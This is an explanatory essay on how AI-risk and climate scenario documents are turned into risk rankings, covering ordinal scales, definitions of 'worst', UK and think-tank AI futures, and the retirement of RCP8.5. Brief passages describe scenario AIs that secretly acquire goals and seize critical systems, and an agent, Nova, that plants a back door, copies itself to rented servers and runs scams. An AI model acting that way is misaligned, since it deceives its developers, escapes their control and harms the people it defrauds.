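# How strategy documents turn qualitative scenarios into risk rankings

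## How a described future becomes a place in a ranking

Strategy documents on artificial intelligence often describe several possible futures and then identify the most dangerous. Each future is a scenario, a set of assumptions about who builds the most capable systems, how rival states respond and whether anyone can halt development. To rank the scenarios, an author has to turn these written descriptions into something that can be put in order. Climate researchers, forecasters and officials who assess national risks face the same task.

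Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: an international "off switch" followed by a halt, a US government race to superintelligence, continued light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and their paper focuses on human extinction, which they think likely if people lose control of AI systems. They rate each response Low, Mid or High for the risk of loss of control, misuse, war, and bad lock-in (a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, that becomes permanent). They say the ratings follow mainly from their general descriptions of the responses. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper calls a global halt the only sufficient response.

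### The steps from description to order

Turning descriptions like these into a ranking takes seven steps. The author chooses a list of outcomes, decides how finely to split them, picks one version to represent each, sets a baseline and a time horizon, scores severity and likelihood, combines the scores, and sorts the outcomes by the result. Authors do not always state every step, but the ranking depends on all of them.

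*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a table in which each row holds a scenario, its probability and its damage. A scenario that nobody wrote down cannot be ranked worst. Critics had raised this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents, arguing that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any finite list is therefore incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed an extra row called "other", with its own probability, for everything the analysts had not thought of. Barnett and Scher's table has four rows and no "other", although they expect reality to be some mix of the four.

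Splitting an outcome into variants can change its rank because each variant gets only part of the probability. Suppose one outcome has a 12% chance and an equally severe one has a 7% chance. The first ranks higher, but if it is split into four equally likely variants, each has a 3% chance and the second outcome moves to the top, even though the risks are the same. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) has four broad classes of AI crisis and three two-way distinctions for each, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, which makes eight variants per class if every combination is kept. In an older example from the US National Academies, an assessor can treat either dioxins or the whole class of thousands of organochlorine compounds as the hazard, and the choice has large consequences for the chemical industry.

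Most outcomes still cover a range after splitting, so the author needs to choose one version to score. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts dollar figures on specific scenarios from other papers. For a clash between the United States and China that begins when an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres, it estimates $5.5 trillion, halfway between existing figures of $1 trillion and $10 trillion for a war over Taiwan. For an engineered pandemic, the *Playbook* values each life at $50,000. At $5 million per life, the part of the estimate that comes from deaths would be a hundred times larger.

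The baseline is what the author assumes about policy and behaviour when judging an outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses two baselines, business as usual and a set of "pragmatic mitigations". The paper acknowledges that different experts may have pictured different policies under the second. The time horizon can affect the ranking as much as the baseline does. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening within a decade and a 63% chance within a century. A danger that depends on technology twenty years away scores zero in a ten-year ranking but may come first in a hundred-year one.

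Analysts then score the scenarios. Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes qualitative assessments, which yield adjectives ("small") or comparisons ("bigger than"), from quantitative ones, which yield probabilities and consequences. Some AI papers use the quantitative structure without the numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for instance, divides the danger of losing control of AI into the probability that someone deploys a system with the wrong goals and the expected harm if they do. It argues that wars between smaller states could raise both, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on this.

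Combining the ratings into a ranking takes arithmetic, often done without much comment. If a reader scores Low as 1, Mid as 2 and High as 3, and adds up each scenario's ratings in Barnett and Scher's table, the US race to superintelligence (High on loss of control, war and lock-in, Low on misuse) gets 10. Light regulation (High on loss of control and misuse, Mid on war and lock-in) also gets 10, the sabotage standoff gets 8 and the halt gets 5. The first two tie for worst only if the step from Low to Mid is the same size as the step from Mid to High.

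### What the numbers on a scale mean

Low, Mid and High form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the steps but not the distances between them. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, offered the hardness of minerals as a classic case. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, but its place on the scale does not show how much harder it is. An interval scale also has equal steps. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, and each is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit.

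Stevens judges a statistic by whether it stays the same under every legitimate change of labels. On an interval scale, the legitimate changes are a new unit and a new zero, and neither changes the order of averages. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that preserves order is legitimate, because the labels record only order. Replacing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 50, 9,000 therefore neither adds nor loses information, but it can easily change the order of averages.

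Suppose two outcomes are rated on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Outcome A is certain to reach level 3, while outcome B has a 60% chance of level 1 and a 40% chance of level 5. A's mean level is 3.0 and B's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, so A ranks worse. But if level 1 means close to no deaths, level 3 means 100 and level 5 means a million, then A causes 100 deaths and B an expected 400,000, which makes B 4,000 times worse. This is a rank reversal caused by the scale, not by new evidence about either outcome.

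The numbers need not be that extreme. B's mean is always 40% of the way from the bottom label to the top, whatever the labels are, while A has the value of level 3. A is worse when the labels are evenly spaced, because level 3 is then halfway up, but B is worse if level 3 is below the 40% mark.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how far a scale departs from even spacing, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (a single jump covers the whole range). On this measure, the smallest change that flips A and B scores about 0.12. They also reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing and looked for relabellings that would reverse the sign of a result. About 60% of the results reverse under some order-preserving relabelling, but only about 25% reverse under one that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible. In their experiments, many respondents spaced the levels of a survey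 scale evenly or nearly so.

That is a decent defence of averaging happiness scores, and Stevens himself acknowledged that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. But it doesn't apply well to catastrophes. Suppose a five-level scale runs from no deaths to the death of everyone alive. If the steps are even, level 2 means about two billion deaths. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the spacing measures about 0.87 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's scale, far past the point where A and B swap places in the ranking.

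Some rules do give the same ranking under every relabelling. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, catalogue them, and they include the median, the minimum and the maximum. These rules can disagree with one another: A is worse than B by the median (3 against 1), but B is worse by the maximum (5 against 3). Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, recommend the median for wellbeing surveys, but it is an odd choice for a catastrophe planner, since here it does not reflect B's 40% chance of reaching the top level.

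There is one condition under which the mean is safe too. As Chen and colleagues explain, an order of means survives every relabelling if and only if there is first-order stochastic dominance. Applied to harm, one outcome dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching or passing every level, and a higher chance for some level. The reason is easiest to see with the mean written as a climb up the scale. Call the labels v₁ to v₅ and write P(k+) for the chance of reaching level k or higher:

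mean = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × P(2+) + (v₃ − v₂) × P(3+) + (v₄ − v₃) × P(4+) + (v₅ − v₄) × P(5+)

Relabelling the levels can change the size of the gaps in brackets, but every gap must stay positive. If one outcome's chance is at least as high as its rival's at every level and higher at one or more, its total is larger whatever the size of the gaps. But if the rival's chance is higher at even one level, a critic can widen the gap just below that level until the rival comes out worse.

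A and B fail the condition because A is more likely to reach at least level 3 (100% against 40%), while B is more likely to reach level 5 (40% against zero). If B's milder branch moved from level 1 to level 3, B would dominate, because it would be certain to reach at least level 3 and would still have a 40% chance of reaching level 5. No relabelling could then make A the worse of the two.

Similar reasoning partly ranks the scenarios in Barnett and Scher's table. The halt is rated no higher than any other scenario in any column, so it ranks best however Low, Mid and High are spaced. The worst place depends on the spacing. The US race ranks worst if the step from Mid to High is larger than the step from Low to Mid, and light regulation ranks worst if it is smaller. Adding the columns also requires a judgment that a High for war is as bad as a High for lock-in.

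Dominance also requires that any two results be comparable. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, imagines a writer who wants good coffee and a quiet room and cannot say which matters more. One café offers both with probability 2/3 and neither with probability 1/3. A second offers both, coffee only, or quiet only, each with probability 1/3. For any single result, the first café has at least as high a chance of doing at least that well. Yet it is the worse choice if getting neither is bad enough. Russell fixes this by also testing combinations of results. The chance of getting at least one of the two goods is 2/3 at the first café and 100% at the second. An author who compares mass death with permanent dictatorship faces the same problem, unless the author first says how to rank the two.

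### Four meanings of "worst"

Even with good numbers, "worst" is ambiguous. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the slogan that risk is probability times consequence, because the product can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. They preferred a risk curve, which plots, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Three common meanings of "worst" correspond to different features of this curve. "Worst" can mean the highest expected harm (the sum of probability times harm over all possible results), which is the area under the curve. It can mean the greatest harm if the outcome occurs, which depends on how far the curve extends to the right. It can also mean the highest chance of passing a threshold, which is the curve's height at that threshold. A fourth meaning, hardest to reverse, is captured by the curve only if the measure of damage includes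 how long the damage lasts.

With the invented figures below, each meaning picks a different outcome. The threshold is a million deaths.

| Outcome | Chance | Deaths if it occurs | Expected deaths | Recovery time | Worst by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 10 million | 2 million | 10 years | chance of passing the threshold |
| Q | 5% | 100 million | 5 million | 30 years | expected harm |
| R | 0.1% | 2 billion | 2 million | 200 years | harm if it occurs |
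| S | 1% | 2 million | 20,000 | never | difficulty of reversal |

Documents differ in which measure of harm they use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* uses expected harm. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave two risks the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other. Ranking by the chance of catastrophic harm would therefore separate two risks that tie on mean severity, though the uncertainty ranges overlap and the gap may be noise. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, define "existential risk" as the risk of human extinction or permanent civilizational collapse, so the term itself takes reversibility into account.

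Evidence cannot settle which meaning is right. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984), in *Defining Risk*, called the choice of a definition a political act that expresses the values of whoever makes it. Someone who cares most about keeping options open will put S at the top of that table, even with better estimates of the death tolls.

### Where the descriptions and scores come from

Authors use a few standard methods to describe possible futures. In scenario planning, they combine driving forces, such as regulation and the pace of technical progress, into several stories of the future, then examine what each implies. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, and that the method offers no guidance on which forces to choose.

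Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments, usually used because there are no data on the event. In the Delphi method, a common form, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is on its own and how that likelihood would change if each of the other events happened. Software then uses these estimates to find combinations of events that plausibly go together.

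## Scenario planning: AI futures written by governments and think tanks

Scenario planning began as a way to think about nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, wrote step-by-step accounts of how such a war might start and unfold. A table in his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) ranks seven post-war futures for the United States, from 2 million dead and a one-year economic recovery to 160 million dead and a 100-year recovery. Ranking them by deaths or by recovery time gives the same order.

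Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, wanted to change how managers saw their business. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he recalled that Shell's early scenarios merely combined obvious uncertainties, and managers found little use for them. His team then separated what was bound to happen from what was still uncertain. In his example, heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin makes a flood downstream certain within days. The team also wrote up the calm future that most managers expected and showed that it required three very unlikely things to happen at once. They called it the "three-miracle" scenario, which made clear to managers how unlikely the planners thought it was. By Wack's account, this work prepared Shell for the oil shock of 1973. But he was describing his own work, and his account covers only one company and one shock.

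Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell, popularised a simpler procedure in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Planners list the forces that could shape their future and rank them by importance and uncertainty. The top two, the "critical uncertainties", become the axes of a two-by-two grid, and planners write a scenario for each quadrant. Schwartz advised against writing three scenarios, because readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast.

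The grid stays small because it has only two factors. Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors give 32 and nine give 512. Two recent exercises on AI used five and nine factors, respectively. Both used morphological analysis to remove combinations that contradict themselves, and a good deal of judgment to choose which of the rest to keep.

### The UK government's five futures

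Officials wrote the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The officials listed 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, then grouped them under five headings: capability, access (who controls AI systems and who can use them), safety, use and global cooperation. They gave each heading two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that looked implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to become stories, so a scenario could be dropped even if nobody thought it unlikely or harmless.

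The team also left out any new UK policy, so that departments could test their own ideas against each future. It acknowledged that government inaction until 2030 was implausible. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so excluding new policy led the team to leave out every largely benign future too.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set with the same method. Thirteen government departments and bodies joined the workshops, and 16 outside experts, including people from Google DeepMind and IBM, gave advice or reviewed drafts. The new edition makes job displacement a sixth heading and adds a more hopeful future, Augmented Growth, for balance. The table gives the scores from both editions on the five headings they share. A higher score means more capable, more widely accessible, safer, more widely used or more cooperative.

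| Edition | Future | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
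| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Safety and cooperation are the columns where a low score is most plainly bad. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI has the lowest possible score on both, so it would stay in last place on those columns however the scale was spaced. In that scenario, anyone can download powerful AI agents, criminals attack public services, and terrorist groups work on bioweapons. Yet the Government Office for Science wrote that a different future, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, had "the most potential to end with a catastrophic outcome", despite its safety score of 4. The score describes conditions in 2030, while the quoted judgement is about what might happen next, once people depend on a system too general for anyone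 to test fully. Which future is worst in the first edition therefore depends on whether the reader looks at the state of the world in 2030 or at where it is heading.

The research company Thinks took 32 members of the public through the five scenarios in two workshops each, and they preferred AI Disappoints. One participant said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". AI has since progressed beyond that scenario, in which systems still struggle with multi-step tasks late in the 2020s. The Government Office for Science cites figures from the evaluation group METR showing that, by February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours roughly half the time, up from about 4 minutes two years earlier.

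The 2026 edition also changed the order at the bottom of the safety ranking. Knife's Edge absorbed much of Unpredictable Advanced AI and became Take-Off, and its safety score fell from 4 to 1. "Wild West", which had scored as less safe than Knife's Edge in 2023, became Open Frontier and stayed at 2, so it now scores as safer than Take-Off. The Government Office for Science says it lowered Take-Off's score because of the merger and to fit the story's themes better. The change in order is close to a rank reversal, but not a pure one, because the team also rewrote its evidence base and moved malicious use from the "use" heading to the safety heading, which it renamed "security".

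The merger also removed a useful contrast. In 2023, two futures had the highest capability score, one with poor safety and one with fairly good safety. In 2026, only Take-Off has that score, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. A reader can't tell from the set whether Take-Off is dangerous because progress is fast or because rival states refuse to cooperate. None of the five futures combines very fast progress with strong cooperation, which would help separate these causes.

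### Five stories with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It excluded public backlash because backlash mainly drives other factors, and job losses because they mainly result from other factors. The UK team, by contrast, had given job losses their own heading.

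Each of the nine factors is a yes-or-no question with a threshold. AI research counts as automated, for example, if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. Safeguards against misuse count as sufficient only if they prevent every kind of large-scale misuse, from attacks that kill more than a million people to persuasion that shifts election results by more than 3%. A "no" could mean either kind of misuse happened, so the factor doesn't measure how bad the failure is.

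The team then went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It judged an arms race without automated AI research unrealistic. It also dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) do not lead to large-scale misuse. It did this to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, although it did not consider these futures unlikely. As a result, powerful open-weight models lead to large-scale misuse in every remaining future that includes them.

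The Centre for Future Generations defines a narrow US lead in two conflicting ways, and one of the combinations it discards depends on that definition. In its list of factors, a narrow lead is less than a year ahead of China, but in its reason for discarding the combination, it is at least a year. The combination also has one developer a year ahead of all its competitors. That is close to a contradiction if the US lead is under a year, but if the lead is longer, the combination describes an ordinary future in which a single American company is well ahead of everyone.

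The team grouped what was left into about ten narratives and sent drafts to 20 outside experts from academia, civil society and government. It excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict between states. Some reviewers thought a long, tense rivalry was also possible, so the team wrote both endings. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present the five final scenarios: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

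A third, simpler exercise, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), sets out four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's summary, the scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress, and the paper drew on expert opinion and trial indicators of AI capability. Ranking scenarios by speed of progress is easier to defend than ranking them by harm, because it doesn't require judging whether war is worse than mass unemployment.

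These exercises are not independent. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Hobbs and Docherty, among other experts, and Hobbs also advised the UK team on its 2026 edition. The Centre took the UK's first edition as support for its choice of method. Any agreement among the three sets about what matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent exercises would be.

### Documents that decline to rank

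The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it so that readers would take each future seriously. Neither publishes a ranking by harm, though both give readers plenty of help in forming one.

Both sets run roughly from slow progress to fast. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the computing power behind the largest AI models initially grows 2.5 times a year in The Plateau, 3 times in Big AI, 3.25 times in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 times in Take-off. The UK set ends with its worst case, Take-Off, where an AI system has secretly acquired its own goals and controls critical systems. It is also the story in which the Government Office for Science raises the possibility of an existential threat. Danger does not always rise with speed in the scores,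 though the order of the stories can suggest that it does. Slow-moving Open Frontier scores worse for security (2) than the faster Augmented Growth (5).

How the scenarios rank also depends on the reader's job. In Transformation Economy, AI pushes unemployment to recession levels, profits flow overseas and UK growth falls. Unemployment is even higher in Take-Off, but the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. A finance ministry that cares mainly about growth would rank Transformation Economy last. The Government Office for Science invites this kind of ranking by asking readers which scenario is "best" for the UK or for the objective they are responsible for.

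The UK charts make comparison harder. Each future appears as a shape on six axes, and a higher score always pushes the shape outwards, even for job displacement, where a high score means many people lose their jobs. The written description of Slow Burn's chart therefore calls it "weak" on displacement, although few people lose their jobs in that future. The six scores add up to 13 for Slow Burn and 18 for Take-Off, so Take-Off has the higher total even though it is the future with a deceptive AI in charge of critical systems.

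Readers can partly rank the think tank's scenarios by their titles. In Özcan and colleagues' set, The Plateau ends in either A Bright Winter or Decentralised Mayhem, and Diplomacy ends in either Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause. Within each pair, the titles make the writers' preference clear without a score. But the titles are more one-sided than the stories. In Licensed Utopia, a few licensed companies hold great power, and unemployment rises where labour protections are weak. A Bright Winter includes a crash in AI stocks and the collapse of many start-ups. The titles also don't help readers compare endings across pairs, such as whether a wave of cyberattacks in Decentralised Mayhem is worse than Silicon Blackmail, where three companies can force governments to drop regulation.

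The Centre for Future Generations did some of its ranking before it wrote any scenarios. In its reasons for choosing the nine factors, it calls misaligned advanced AI "existentially dangerous", while it says that misuse can be "catastrophic". It also says there that effective governance will likely require a global framework, a policy conclusion that helped determine which futures the team explored.

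The think tank's press release, *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, went further by giving one kind of future a probability of zero, although the study assigns no probabilities. Its argument is that large changes occur in every scenario examined. But the team had selected factors for their power to change major decisions, so a scenario without large changes was unlikely to be included. Similarly, the first theme that Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* lists as "discovered" through the project is that AI may accelerate its own progress, but automated AI research was one of the nine factors the team started with.

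### What detailed stories do to judgment

Readers can still form their own probabilities when a scenario document leaves them out. The Government Office for Science even asks policymakers whether their proposals make certain scenarios more likely. Psychologists have found that detailed stories distort such judgments in a predictable direction.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Relations could also be suspended without an invasion, so the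 two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, while the first group's was 0.14%. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a cause for the suspension, which makes the suspension easier to imagine.

AI scenarios are full of specific causal details. In Diplomacy, Özcan and colleagues describe an AI agent called Nova that plants a back door in its developer's systems. Months later, a user asks it for fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds the back door, copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft. Each detail makes the story more convincing but less probable. If the story had five links, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. Planners need the probability that any AI system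 escapes its developer's control by any route, which could be far higher.

In a related effect, people tend to judge an outcome more likely when it is split into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a given cause. On average, the students put natural causes at 58%, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the parts added up to 73%. Unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53%, so the split estimates totalled 126%. Natural causes rose by about a quarter and unnatural ones by about two-thirds, so splitting can change how outcomes compare as well as inflate them all. However, Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that a list of untypical examples can lower an estimate.

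Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists judged the chances of broad outcomes for Canada and Japan, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and worked through more detailed scenarios of how each might come about. After the scenario work, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. They had found each scenario plausible in turn and had not lowered the probabilities of the others enough. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas, who were otherwise his better forecasters. Because they were willing to entertain each possibility, they gave too much weight to dramatic change, and their forecasts became less accurate.

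Uneven detail is the main danger when scenarios are used to rank risks. If an author describes five routes to a loss of control over AI but only one to a permanent dictatorship, readers will probably overrate the first outcome relative to the second, even if the author never mentions likelihood.

### Scenarios as tests for plans

Defenders of scenario planning reply that these criticisms miss its purpose, which is to test plans. A bridge engineer can check whether a design would survive a flood without knowing when the flood will come. The Government Office for Science recommends trying a policy in every future, adding a sudden shock, and working backwards from a future that the government wants. It listed AI skills, work on bias and international collaboration as steps that officials would be unlikely to regret in any of its five futures. Using scenarios this way requires no ranking, and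 it is the best argument for the method.

Evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is thin and mixed. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is useful because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in a 2013 experiment that scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded. Studies of real organisations are harder to interpret. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), in *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?*, compared British water companies and IT consultancies that did and did not use scenarios, with mixed results. Even a clear difference would not have shown that scenarios helped, since well-run firms may be more likely to plan. The laboratory findings fit with Tetlock's, because scenarios make more futures seem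 possible, which helps people who are too sure of one future but harms people who then have to put probabilities on all of them.

The defence also stops working when plans involve a trade-off. Suppose one policy does well in four futures and fails badly in Take-Off, while another gives mediocre results in all five. Choosing between them depends on how likely Take-Off is and how bad the failure would be. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds does not avoid the problem, because it gives each future equal weight, and the writers decided how many futures of each kind to include.

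According to the Government Office for Science, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption when it adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and set aside the two in which progress slows.

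## Climate scenarios: the rise and retirement of the highest-emissions case

Climate researchers also set aside outdated scenarios. In April 2026 they set aside the best known, a very high-emissions future named RCP8.5, along with its successor, SSP5-8.5. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls emissions that high "implausible" and introduces a lower scenario as the new highest-emissions case. ScenarioMIP is the group that chooses emissions scenarios for the world's main climate models.

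Climate scenarios include emissions figures, so it is usually easy to tell which one has the highest emissions. Researchers have also had a quarter of a century to compare the scenarios with real emissions. The scenario with the highest emissions is not necessarily the most likely or the most harmful, but readers have often confused the three.

### Four generations of the top scenario

Climate models need a path of future emissions as input, but nobody can forecast emissions a century ahead. Researchers therefore start from a story about population, growth, technology and policy. They use integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, land use and the economy, to work out what emissions would follow.

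In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios in its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). Six modelling teams built them on four storylines: rapid growth with converging incomes (A1), self-reliant regions (A2), a cleaner service economy (B1) and local solutions (B2). None included new climate policy. A1 came in three versions with different energy technologies, and the fossil-fuel version, A1FI, had the highest emissions.

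RCP8.5 followed in 2011 as one of four Representative Concentration Pathways, which researchers picked to represent the many scenarios already in the literature. The 8.5 is the change in Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of the "baseline" scenarios (those without climate policy) available at the time, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*. In the scenario, global CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) added five fuller narratives in 2017, and SSP5-8.5 combined the 8.5 figure with SSP5, a narrative of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels.

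Hausfather (2026) ran the highest-emissions scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief. The differences in the table therefore come from emissions, not from changes in climate science.

| Top scenario | Year | World it describes | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | 2000 | Rapid growth on fossil fuels | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
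| RCP8.5 | 2011 | No climate policy, five times as much coal | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2017 | Rapid growth on fossil fuels | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | 2026 | Rival regions abandon climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

RCP8.5 is the hottest of the four even though SSP5-8.5 has higher CO2 emissions, because RCP8.5 has considerably more methane and nitrous oxide.

### The 2001 dispute over probabilities

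The SRES team described all 40 scenarios as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". Users asked for a smaller set, so the modelling teams agreed on one "marker" scenario to illustrate each storyline. The IPCC stressed that no scenario was more probable than the others in its family.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in 2001 to the refusal to assign probabilities to the SRES scenarios. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques that experts use to control known biases. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, defended the refusal. Their side argued that researchers don't know, or don't agree on, how the systems behind climate change work, so experts' probabilities might misrepresent the uncertainty.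 The IPCC's *2.2 Scenarios*, part of its 2001 assessment, states that probabilities for the long-range future "cannot be rigorously assigned".

Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues developed the argument further in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), warning that decision-makers would trust whichever expert probabilities suited their own values. They proposed starting from a policy instead. An analyst simulates thousands of futures, separates those in which the policy works from those in which it fails, and looks for what the failures have in common. The analyst then calculates how likely those conditions would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. In one study of this kind, the choice of near-term emissions cuts depended mainly on the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of high climate variability.

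In this approach, the worst future is the one in which a particular plan fails, so different planners could name different worst futures. The method needs fewer probabilities, but as with other uses of scenarios to test plans, someone still has to judge how likely the bad futures are. Lempert and colleagues also acknowledged that analysts have to choose which models, ranges and policies to include.

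Without probabilities, readers may also take "equally valid" to mean "equally likely". SRES had six scenario groups in four families, with three of the groups in A1. A1FI has a probability of 1 in 6 if the groups are weighted equally, but 1 in 12 if the families are weighted equally and A1's share is split evenly among its groups. Weighting all 40 scenarios equally would be no better, because many of them were attempts to reproduce one model's marker scenario with another model (Parson, Burkett and colleagues, 2007, *Global-Change Scenarios*). Other researchers later scored the storylines for internal consistency, but that doesn't measure likelihood either.

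### How the top case became "business as usual"

Schneider had expected readers to supply their own probabilities, and many did so with RCP8.5. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that some research papers labelled it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing about climate change. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2026 paper, told them it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and "always meant like that". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

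The label "business as usual" was wrong for RCP8.5 in two ways. PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from a Canadian climate research centre, uses the phrase to mean current policies without significant further emissions cuts, whereas RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy at all. RCP8.5 was also not the only possible outcome without climate policy, since some baseline scenarios had total CO2 emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

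Hausfather and Peters criticised the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 in *Nature* in 2020. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, replied that he would happily drop the term but did not find the change "very substantive". That is fair for climate models, which produce the same results whatever the input is called, but the label matters a great deal when officials rank risks. The average baseline scenario leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, so an official who took RCP8.5 as the expected result of inaction would start more than a degree too high.

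Published probabilities might not have prevented the mistake. Experts asked in 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in coal use, might have given RCP8.5 a high probability.

In May 2026, US president Donald Trump wrongly claimed in a post that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had neither designed nor retired RCP8.5, and the scenario was never a forecast.

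### What changed in 2026

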